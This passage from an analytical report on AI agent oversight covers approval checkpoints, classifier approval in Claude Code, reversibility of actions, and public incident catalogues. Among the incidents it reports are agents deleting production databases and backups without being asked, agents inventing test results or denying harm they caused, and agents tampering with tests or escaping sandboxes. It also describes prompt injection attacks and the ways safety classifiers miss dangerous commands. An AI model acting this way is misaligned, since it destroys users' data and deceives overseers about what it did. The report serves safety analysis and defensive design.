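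People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read the plans, but it isn't evidence that plan reviews catch danger, because users may have rejected many plans as a matter of taste. Still, two reviews that someone reads may be more useful than 40 that nobody reads, so deployment B could be about as safe as A despite having many more actions per checkpoint.

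### When a classifier gives the approval

In auto mode, a classifier gives most of the approvals that a human otherwise would. Auto mode prompts the user to step in after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is available, the process ends. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, so the February approval figures describe a product with a different default. The number of actions per human checkpoint should have risen for many users since then, because the classifier's approvals don't count as human checkpoints.

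Anthropic's data indicate that auto mode sessions involve less harm than sessions with manual approval, even though Claude takes more actions per human checkpoint in auto mode. The company examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Claude took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

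This was not an experiment, because users choose the mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is risky. Kai, for example, uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to checking each item when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't harm rates for all use, and they come from the company that sells the product. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that more human approvals reliably mean less harm.

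The classifier also misses some actions it should block, at a rate that depends on the test. It let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions collected from Anthropic's staff. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed change does not authorise overwriting the repository's history.

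Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. More broadly, it argues that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, and should ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. That position suits a company whose product requires fewer approvals, but the experiment supports it for routine coding, where there can be hundreds of approval prompts a day. The argument is less convincing for work with only a few decisions, when an expert has time to consider each one.

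### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone, and the system produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review, and ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the details.

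The table treats each prescription as one consequential action and a physician's review of it as one checkpoint, even when two physicians take part.

| Stage | Physician review | Ratio if later review counts | Ratio if only prior review counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 1 | 1 |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 1 | No checkpoints |
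| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect | Up to 10 | No checkpoints |

Between the first two stages, the ratio stays at 1 if a review after the event counts as a checkpoint, and becomes undefined if it doesn't. For an acne cream, such a review probably should count, since a physician who disagrees can tell the patient to stop using it, and a few days' use is unlikely to do much damage. The same weekly review would be of little use for a drug that could cause serious harm with the first dose.

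The patient also sees what the system has done and can refuse the prescription. Counting patients as checkpoints would keep the ratio at 1 throughout, but most patients can't judge whether a prescription is right. A novice who approves a shell command usually can't judge it either, so a count of checkpoints should record who does the checking.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state, no matter how much time has passed. The agreement rate has the same weakness as Claude Code's acceptance rate, because it rises if the system improves but also if reviewers stop reading. In the first stage, two physicians review each case independently, which makes it less likely that the rate rises because of inattention.

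If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 500 patients, that limit falls to about 0.6%. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests could show whether the system agrees with physicians, but not how patients react to the treatments it chooses.

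In the last stage, a mistaken prescription has roughly a 90% chance of escaping review unless the patient has a problem or asks for help. This is tolerable because the system's permissions do not expand as reviews become less frequent. It may prescribe only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, and anything else goes to a clinician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits Nolla to the services in its proposal and requires all parties to sign any change to it. The number of prescriptions per checkpoint can therefore rise tenfold, and mistakes may become more common, but the worst action the system is allowed to take is still prescribing the wrong topical treatment.

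## Can the agent's permitted actions be undone?

An acne cream and a drug whose first dose does permanent damage can involve the same number of actions per checkpoint. They differ in reversibility, which depends on how much of a mistake remains after someone tries to correct it.

### Five grades of reversibility

How reversible an action is depends on who can restore the earlier state, how fast and at what cost, and on whether anyone notices the mistake in time. If only a cloud provider's staff can restore a deleted database, and they need two days, the deletion is reversible but the company still loses two days of business.

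*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) grades agents' actions from R0 to R4. An R0 action changes nothing outside the agent. After an R1 action, the agent can restore the earlier state exactly. After an R2 action, it can reach an acceptable equivalent with a known, limited amount of effort. Recovery from an R3 action takes another person, an outside process or open-ended effort. Nothing can undo or make up for an R4 action.

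Exact restoration is possible only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the changed state. The table applies the scale to some common actions.

| Action | Likely grade | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Committing code to a local repository | R1 | Whether anyone has built on the commit |
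| Deleting a file that has a backup | R1 or R3 | Whether the agent can restore the backup or needs an administrator |
| Deleting a file that has no backup | R4 | Whether another copy turns up |
| Making a payment | R2 to R4 | Whether a refund is guaranteed, needs the recipient's consent or is impossible |
| Emailing a customer | R4 | A second email can correct the first but can't unsend it |
| Disclosing a private record | R4 | Nothing makes the record private again |

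Whether an action can be undone may also change with time. *NaSh* (2025), a proposal for a command line that accepts plain-language requests, notes that some services may allow an undo only within a time limit. If one service calls several others, the earliest of their deadlines applies. The paper also notes that a cloud service may reverse an action without refunding the payment.

Whether an action can be undone doesn't determine how severe it is. An agent that takes a hospital's booking system offline for an hour may do serious harm even if it restores everything afterwards. Sending an unnecessary thank-you email is irreversible but harmless. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat severity as a separate question.

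### Reversible steps with an irreversible result

Suppose an agent has access to a folder and its only backup. Either deletion alone is reversible, because the folder can be restored from the backup and the agent can make a new backup from the folder, but deleting both loses the data. A check that graded each deletion from the starting state would allow both, so the grade has to depend on what the agent has already done.

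Disclosures can build up in the same way. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates an outage. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message to the on-call team. Each step is routine, and the first three change nothing outside the company's own files. But if the summary includes the key, the message discloses it.

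Other people's work can also make an action harder to undo. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit to a different paragraph, and then tried to remove only the agent's edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the later edit in all four versions of the test. A merge that compared versions of the file removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve the conflict.

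Similarly, in a database test, dropping a table the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check that compared it only with the starting state would have missed the loss.

The order of actions matters too. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action limits which corrections are possible later. An agent that books a non-refundable venue before confirming the date has fewer options than one that books it last.

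### Deployment D: reviewing only the irreversible actions

Of the three deployments so far, only C includes irreversible actions. The person who reviews C's plan doesn't see the exact commands before they run, so all four irreversible actions go ahead without prior review.

Deployment D is the same as C, except that a person reviews each of the four irreversible actions just before it happens and reviews nothing else.

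| Deployment | Human checkpoints | Actions per checkpoint | Irreversible actions | Irreversible actions without prior review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

D has ten times as many actions per checkpoint as A, but a reviewer still sees every irreversible action before it happens. The placement of the checkpoints matters as well as their number. If the four reviews came after every tenth action instead, the ratio would still be 10, but the reviewer might see all four irreversible actions only after they had happened.

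In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) argues that good results elsewhere should never make up for a failed mandatory check. By the same reasoning, a low average number of actions per checkpoint doesn't excuse one unreviewed deletion. Zabolotnii also counts a review only if a qualified person can finish it before the deadline. If nobody can, the agent has to wait or stop.

D still depends on how carefully people review requests. If each action has a 1% chance of being a mistake, as in the earlier illustration, C has about a 4% chance of a lasting loss. Anthropic's paid testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands. If D's reviewers catch the same share of mistakes, the chance falls only to 3.4%. If they catch 89%, as the auto mode classifier did, it falls to 0.4%. People would probably read four requests more carefully than 40, although the testers missed most of the dangerous commands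 even early in a session.

D also leaves the other 36 actions unreviewed. Nobody reviews the final result, so a reversible mistake could go unnoticed until the backup needed to fix it expires. A fifth review at the end would largely solve this and lower the ratio to 8.

### Eight tool calls in a thousand

D saves effort only if irreversible actions are rare, and Anthropic's data suggests that they are. The company estimates that they make up 0.8% of tool calls, or about 8,000 of the nearly one million in its sample. Claude classified each call separately, using the surrounding instructions and conversation, and counted actions such as emailing a customer as irreversible.

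The true share could be higher or lower. Claude may not be able to tell whether a deleted record has a backup, or whether an apparent payment is part of a test. Because it judged calls one at a time, it could not detect a series of reversible calls that together cause a permanent loss. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, such as coding agents that edit files repeatedly, than to agents that make few, such as one that makes a single bank transfer a day.

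Even if the share is right, these few calls can carry most of the loss. Suppose mistakes are equally likely in reversible and irreversible calls. The irreversible calls then account for more than half the expected loss if a mistake in one costs, on average, over 124 times as much as a mistake in a reversible call (0.992 / 0.008). If the costs are $10,000 and $10, the irreversible calls' share of the expected loss is:

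(0.008 × 10,000) / (0.008 × 10,000 + 0.992 × 10) ≈ 89%

These costs are invented, and many irreversible calls, such as routine emails, would cost little if they went wrong. To find where its own risk lies, a company would have to estimate the cost of its agent's worst few actions, because the number of irreversible calls and their average cost wouldn't show it.

### 290 reports of agents misusing files

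*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) draws on 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where programmers report software faults. The paper assesses impact only in the 207 reports that described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, since the other 83 described only a weakness. Each percentage below excludes reports that lacked the relevant information.

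In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project folder, to system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, because the command line treats "~" as shorthand for that directory. Git, the version-control program that most coding projects use, would not have helped, because it restores only the files it tracks inside the project.

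Agents were poor at noticing what they had done. In 68% of the reports, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it gave a false account, for example by inventing test results. Users did better, with 83% noticing immediately and 10% later. The remaining 8% never found out, typically because an attacker had stolen their credentials and only a security researcher had noticed.

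Recovery was easy in 31% of the reports, often with a single Git command, and took substantial effort in 29%. The loss was permanent in the other 40% (total in 23%, partial in 17%).

This 40% is a share of reported harm, while Anthropic's 0.8% is a share of all tool calls, so the two don't conflict. People are also more likely to report a lost home directory than a deletion they quickly reversed, so permanent losses are probably overrepresented. The study can't show how often agents destroy files, but it does show that the usual safeguard, a version-controlled project folder, doesn't protect against a large part of the harm that people report.

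### Staging, snapshots and rewinding

Zhong and colleagues' remedy is YoloFS, a layer of software between the agent and the disk. The agent sees its changes as if they were real, but YoloFS holds them separately until the user accepts them. It takes a snapshot after each command and lists the files that changed, so the agent can spot a mistake and return to an earlier snapshot. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user for permission before the agent opens files in sensitive locations.

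The test of YoloFS used 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a tool for tidying code also deleted the documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in only one project, where it inspected the program and asked the user first. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight projects and accepted the changes in the other three. In one of those three, a script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which Claude took to be normal. The user could still reject those changes, but the test did not measure whether a user would notice them.

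On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS cut how often users had to respond from 0.9 to 0.4 times per task, with about the same success rate (99%, against 98% without it). Users had fewer checkpoints and better protection against lasting damage, a combination that the number of actions per checkpoint alone would not predict. But the projects in the damage tests had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a missing file is much easier to spot there than in a large company's codebase.

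Cordon extends staging beyond files. It makes local changes in a shadow copy and holds outgoing messages and requests in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. In the outage example, it can trace the message back to the logs that contained the key. Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect. It stopped all 45 in time, while a set of rules modelled on existing defences stopped 14. The researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon tracks, so the perfect score shows that the design works, but not what share of real accidents it would prevent. Holding messages back also works badly for jobs in which the agent needs a reply before it can continue.

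*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's context and working files together, so that an agent that gets stuck can return to an earlier point with a summary of what it learned. On 82 long engineering tasks, agents using the system completed more work than agents that carried on from the current state or restarted, with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. With GPT-5.4, agents that had every action safety-checked before it ran completed markedly less than agents that carried on without the check. These results measure completed work, so they don't show whether the agents did less harm.

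AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's workspace. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains this limit by distinguishing an agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which software can restore only in part. This mismatch could cause mistakes. For example, an agent whose context is cut back to before it sent an email may send the email again, unless the summary mentions that it was sent.

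A dry run avoids the need for an undo by simulating the plan and showing the user the predicted changes before anything happens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends dry runs and advises telling users clearly when an action can't be undone. A dry run's prediction can be wrong, though. In the YoloFS test, a dry run based on the script's name would have missed the deleted documentation, whereas staging showed what the command did.

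Few systems offer any way to undo an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had methods for reversing effects outside the agent.

### Blocking or asking before irreversible actions

If nobody can undo an action, the remaining option is to intervene before it happens. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, tested a program that blocks such actions automatically. For each proposed call, POLAR looks for a series of steps that would reverse it and scores each step from 0 to 1. The series gets the score of its weakest step:

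score of the series = min(score of step 1, score of step 2, …)

A reliable, complete reversal scores close to 1, a partial one such as a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an irreversible effect scores 0. POLAR blocks any call below 0.80. Suppose a booking can be cancelled reliably, but the fee lowers its score by a quarter, to 0.75. POLAR then blocks the booking even if the customer asked for it.

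In simulated customer service, POLAR raised the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and type of business. Scores for airline bookings rose for four of the six models, but gpt-oss-120B's score in retail fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Some legitimate requests require an action that nobody can fully reverse, so blocking all such actions also blocks useful work. The task score doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented, so it might still be worthwhile where mistakes do serious harm.

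Requiring evidence or confirmation is less drastic. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. One version of the scaffold had a gate that blocked rollbacks and deletions until the agent cited evidence from the workspace or the user confirmed a second time. The gate reduced this over-correction by about 72%. A written rule that required similar evidence, with no gate to enforce it, reduced it by about 69%. The gate's advantage was small in this test, but a gate would still work if context compaction removed the rule.

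Basing requests on reversibility won't always keep them rare. Waghmare and Sufi applied their grades to recorded runs from two benchmarks and counted how often an agent would have had to ask before an action graded R2 or higher. In 1,209 harmless runs, the agent would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under a simple rule based on whether a call reads or writes. Deployment D has few reviews because 36 of its 40 actions are reversible. An agent that mostly makes bookings and payments would need many more reviews.

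### When an undo doesn't work

The grades are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi compiled grades for 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample with suggestions from an AI system. Of the 148 new ratings, 75 matched the original grades, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The review shows how much the grades depend on assumptions, such as who can restore the data and whether outsiders have seen it. It can't establish which grades are correct, because only one author did it, with AI assistance.

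In experiments, whether an action could be undone also depended on context. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored text in a richer editor. Git's usual way of undoing a commit worked in ordinary cases, but when the commit was part of an unfinished merge, this method restored the files and lost Git's record of the merge. The type of system matters even more. Zheng and colleagues count a code commit as reversible but not a control command in a chemical plant.

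Backups can also be lost together with the data they protect. Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. At the software company PocketOS, an agent deleted a production database along with the backups stored beside it. An agent that can restore a backup without help recovers faster, but the same credentials may let it destroy the backup. One solution is to let the agent read backups but not change or delete them. YoloFS similarly lets the agent move between snapshots, but only the user can make the agent's changes permanent.

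Agents may also take more risks when their actions can be undone. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) found that agents acted more often on incomplete information when they could reverse the action, and rarely mentioned it. In one condition, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of those runs. Reversibility could therefore make mistakes more frequent but less severe. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused, so users need a record of changes that doesn't depend on the agent's account.

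Restoring a snapshot can't undo disclosure, which made up 17% of the harm in Zhong and colleagues' reports. A company can replace a leaked password to limit further misuse, but it can't replace a patient's medical history. *Parallax* (2026) recommends human approval before irreversible actions that affect outside systems. Keeping secrets where the agent can't read them is safer still.

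## What do reports of real incidents blame?

Public incident reports describe agents with live credentials, often working for people who were busy with something else, a situation benchmarks rarely reproduce. Two catalogues from autumn 2026 collect such reports, but they differ on how much of the harm involves an attacker. Dividing the blame among model, scaffold, permissions and environment also takes more judgement than their counts suggest.

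### What the two catalogues include

Wang and colleagues compiled the ROGUE-AI catalogue to choose incidents for their reconstructions. An event qualifies if an AI agent acted through a tool, the action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal, and the first report appeared between January 2025 and October 2026. Demonstrations count only if they were carried out on products already on the market rather than on research prototypes.

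AI agents found 253 incidents on the web and compared each with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own post-mortem. They confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Wang and colleagues considered 199 of these 244 eligible, leaving out incidents in which the agent did not choose the harmful action and those that nobody could reproduce without training a model. Only 29 of the 199 are sourced solely to news stories.

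*The Agent Incident Registry* covers a broader range of incidents. Its 487 records date from 2022 to early September 2026 and include cases in which an AI system was attacked or a person acted on its output. Another 44 concern physical machines that don't use generative AI. Every record must quote a source word for word, which shows that somebody made the claim but not that it is true.

In 336 of the records, a generative system itself took the action. Of those, 81 (24%) involved realised harm, meaning a real person or organisation suffered the consequences. Most of the others are demonstrations of what could happen. The 24% is a poor guide to deployed agents because it depends heavily on which sources publish reports. One security research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and without the ten largest sources the share rises to 40%.

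### Accidents in use, attacks in demonstrations

ROGUE-AI covers 199 incidents. Of these, 72 caused harm in real-world use, and 62 of those involved no attacker. The most common result was data loss (32 incidents).

All but one of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated had an adversary, and 76 used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Prompt injection accounts for only 2 of the 72 real-world harms. Researchers presumably have more reason to publish a clever way to steal data from a well-known product than a case of an agent confusing two databases.

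The contrast may also be partly due to what victims notice. A company soon discovers that its database is gone, but it may never learn that an agent sent a copy of a file to a stranger. Real-world attacks are therefore probably underreported compared with accidents.

The registry has a much larger share of attacks than ROGUE-AI. Of its 81 cases of realised harm by generative systems, 44 were attacks observed in the wild and 34 had no adversary. Part of the gap comes from differences in which incidents each dataset counts. ROGUE-AI puts ten attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group and excludes incidents caused by an agent's malicious owner, and the registry starts three years earlier. The finding that most harm is accidental is therefore much less secure than ROGUE-AI's 62 out of 72 suggests.

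Accidents make up a growing share of the incidents in ROGUE-AI. The catalogue has 13 incidents without an attacker from 2025 and 77 from January to October 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. More agents with live access or more interest from journalists could explain the rise in accidents.

### Sorting the causes by component

Wang and colleagues assigned each incident one root cause. They did not sort the causes by component, so the last two columns below are open to argument.

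| Root cause | All 199 | Harm in the wild (72) | Most natural component | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target: the agent acts on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount | 25 | 23 | Environment | Model, for not checking, or permissions, for allowing access |
| Unchecked authority: the agent takes a high-impact step that a human process would confirm or limit | 27 | 21 | Permissions | Model, for not asking |
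| Goal overreach: the agent leaves its scope, tampers with tests or escapes a sandbox | 27 | 10 | Model | Permissions, for a weak sandbox |
| Instruction disregard: the agent breaks an explicit rule | 8 | 7 | Model | Scaffold, if it lost the rule |
| Untrusted instruction: the agent obeys text from an untrusted source | 82 | 2 | Environment | Model, for obeying |
| Other causes, such as malicious components and invented facts | 30 | 9 | Varies | |

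On the most natural reading, the environment accounts for 25 of the 72 harms, permissions for 21 and the model for 17. But the 23 wrong-target incidents could be assigned to almost any cause. When an agent deletes the live database instead of the test copy, for example, the agent has made a mistake, the environment made the two easy to confuse, and the credential worked on both. Assigning these incidents to the model raises its share from 24% to 56%, while assigning them to permissions raises that share from 29% to 61%. Someone who already favours either explanation can therefore classify the incidents so that it accounts for most of the harms.

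The labelling rules also lower the count for permissions. When several causes fit, labellers choose the one closest to the agent's decision, and use "unchecked authority" only if nothing else applies. If an agent with needlessly broad credentials deletes the wrong database, they therefore label the incident "wrong target".

The scheme has no category for scaffold failures, so none appear in the counts. The nearest category, "platform flaw", covers failures of the vendor's own infrastructure, which Wang and colleagues exclude from the 199. They describe how OpenClaw's context compaction lost the instruction not to delete Summer Yue's emails, but a labeller has to put that incident in another category. The counts are therefore no evidence that scaffold failures are rare.

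AI models did most of the labelling. Another model labelled the 72 incidents again without access to the first labels. For 66 incidents, its labels matched the first ones on whether there was an attacker, but for 17 it gave a different root cause. That is decent agreement for such a difficult judgement, though 17 changes would be enough to change the ranking of the causes.

### PocketOS and the disputed token

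On 24 April 2026, an AI agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account from the victim's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. While working in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single request to delete the volume, which held the live data.

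Crane and Railway disagree about how far Crane could have limited the token's access. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and writes that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete volumes. According to Crane, nobody could limit a Railway token to one operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token had account-wide access, the broadest kind, and that customers could already create tokens for a single workspace or project, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious.

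Both accounts may be partly right. Railway's narrower tokens restrict where they work, but Abdelwahab doesn't mention one that could only change domains. A token restricted to staging would probably have prevented the deletion, unless the two environments shared the volume. On either account, the agent could do much more than Crane meant to authorise, and the dispute is over whether the customer or the host should have prevented that.

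Crane also asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, although much of the coverage treated it as a confession. A model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened. Wang and colleagues disregard agents' accounts because, in their tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

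Even if the explanation is accurate, it fits three root causes: wrong target (the guess about staging), instruction disregard (the broken rule) and unchecked authority (the all-purpose token).

The loss also turned out to be less severe than first reported. About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Crane confirmed in a 27 April message reproduced by Tom's Hardware. Someone cataloguing the incident from the first account would record a permanent loss instead of the few days' disruption that later accounts support.

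Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletion requests sent directly by software, like the agent's, took effect at once. As far as the customer could tell, the agent's deletion was therefore irreversible. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to direct requests.

Some press reports also confused the components. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, although Anthropic supplied only the model. A reader relying on that description couldn't tell a failure of the model from a failure of the scaffold.

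### DataTalks.Club and the unread plan

In early 2026, Claude Code destroyed the systems behind DataTalks.Club, a site that offers data engineering courses. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, explained in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he had wanted to move a second website to Amazon's cloud. He decided to run both sites on shared infrastructure. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude advised against this, but Grigorev thought separate setups weren't worth the trouble or cost.

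Grigorev managed the infrastructure with Terraform, a program that can create or destroy whole sets of servers, networks and databases. The agent ran `terraform destroy`, which deleted the live database and the snapshots he was counting on as backups. Amazon's support staff restored the data within about a day.

Sources explain the incident differently. Fortune gives the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the software unable to tell live systems from duplicates that were safe to delete. That explanation places the fault in the environment. Tom's Hardware blames improper supervision. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* reports that Grigorev described a chain of small decisions that each sounded reasonable. Wang and colleagues classify the incident as a wrong target.

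The case for blaming supervision is good. Terraform's `plan` command lists proposed changes and its `apply` command carries them out, so a person can review the list in between. Grigorev let Claude Code run both commands without reviewing the plan himself. A commenter in dsr12's (2026) thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* argued that it makes no difference whether a person or a bot runs the commands, since the two steps exist so that the plan gets checked first.

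Lack of capability is a less likely explanation. Claude had warned against sharing the infrastructure, so it could recognise the general risk, and the user, Grigorev, knows Terraform well enough to teach it.

### Kiro and the AWS outage

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), failed after an engineer used Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the Financial Times report that made the incident public, Kiro chose to delete and recreate the system, causing a 13-hour outage. The agent had an operator's permissions, and AWS did not yet require a second person to review such changes.

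Amazon rejects this account. In a public statement, it attributes the disruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions an engineer or program works under). The company argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It adds that the failure affected one service, which helps customers track their costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. It calls the newspaper's report of a second outage entirely false.

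Amazon also told the newspaper that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The company called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", as quoted in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

The distinction between a misconfigured role and an autonomy problem holds only if autonomy is a property of the model. An agent with unexpectedly broad permissions and no reviewer has more autonomy in practice, and in that sense a misconfigured role is a typical autonomy problem.

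Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error but points out that an agent did. This is a fair reply to Amazon, but one event can't establish that the agent was the reason. That would require comparing how often agents and engineers with the same role delete a live system. Amazon's statement also leaves out what Kiro did and whether it asked first, so nobody outside Amazon can judge the model's part.

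Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial interest in blaming the settings. But its new safeguards include a human checkpoint, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which suggests the company did not think correcting one role was enough.

### A Swedish television season

The Swedish edition of the reality show *The Challenge* lost its finished edit in October 2026, about a month before the premiere. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) cited sources who told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the whole project. The headline presented this as fact, although the broadcaster, TV4, had confirmed only a technical breakdown and said it knew nothing about any AI involvement. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026), published the same day, treated the claim as disputed.

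TV4 then investigated and blamed "the human factor". Tom's Hardware mentioned this finding in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, but the headline still attributed the deletion to an agent. Later coverage gave TV4's version more prominence. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reported human error, a failed backup and a premiere delayed until 2027. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported TV4's denial.

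Wang and colleagues noticed the conflict when they checked the story against TV4's findings, and left the incident out. A catalogue based on headlines would have included it as an example of an agent with too much access.

TV4's explanation isn't conclusive either, because the broadcaster was investigating its own programme. The phrase "human error" also doesn't by itself rule out an agent, since Amazon used "user error" for the Kiro incident. But TV4 also denied that AI was responsible, and the claim that it was comes from unnamed sources. Both sides say the backup failed. Whoever deleted the edit, that failure meant months of repeated work instead of a brief restoration.

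### The missing denominator

Nobody can calculate a harm rate without knowing how many sessions there were in all. A catalogue contains only harmful sessions, and only those that somebody reported. If N is the number of sessions, h the harm rate and r the chance that a harmful session becomes a public report, then:

expected reports = N × h × r

The number of reports in a catalogue depends on how many sessions agents run, how often those sessions cause harm and how often people report the harm. Many combinations of the three give the same count. Suppose a catalogue holds 40 reports about agents that run unattended and 10 about agents that ask for approval, and that people report harm equally often in both groups. The unattended agents' harm rate is twice as high if they run twice as many sessions, but half as high if they run eight times as many.

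*The Agent Incident Registry* labels each event by how independently the agent acted. Among the 336 records in which a generative system acted, realised harm seems to rise steeply with autonomy.

| Autonomy in the event | Records | With realised harm | From vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 92% |
| Asks for approval | 25 | 8% | 92% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 69% |
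| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 44% |

The last column explains much of the pattern. Disclosures and demonstrations almost never involve a victim, and they make up most of the records for the less autonomous systems. When the registry's researchers adjusted every group in the full catalogue to have the same mix of sources, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. These figures are still shaky because the approval group has so few events from actual use.

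The labels describe what the agent did in the event, regardless of the product's settings. If an agent that normally asks for approval deletes a database without asking, the event may be labelled semi-autonomous. Approval prompts would then look safer than they are, because some of their failures are counted under another label.

The chance that a harmful session becomes public varies too. The press is more likely to report a deleted company database than a quietly corrupted spreadsheet, and it seldom reports controls that work as intended. Companies that publish more also look worse. ROGUE-AI has 53 incidents involving Anthropic's products, 50 involving OpenAI's and 22 involving Google's. Wang and colleagues think these numbers reflect how many users each company has and how open it is. The totals for Anthropic and OpenAI include incidents from the companies' own evaluations.

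Older reporting systems have similar limits. The registry cites NASA's voluntary system for reporting aviation incidents, and NASA warns that these reports can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen.

The catalogues also lack the information needed to compare capability, actions per checkpoint and reversibility. Public reports seldom specify the model's version or the scaffold, so a researcher often can't look up a capability score. The registry's field for tool access is "unknown" in all 487 records, and its researchers couldn't analyse the agents' authority or the reversibility of their actions because too few sources describe either. In 390 records, it is unclear from the sources whether any safeguard worked. These gaps would be hard to fill later, because many agents record a user's authorisation only in ordinary conversation, as Hua and colleagues found, and the provider often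 holds the logs.

### Data for a real test of prediction

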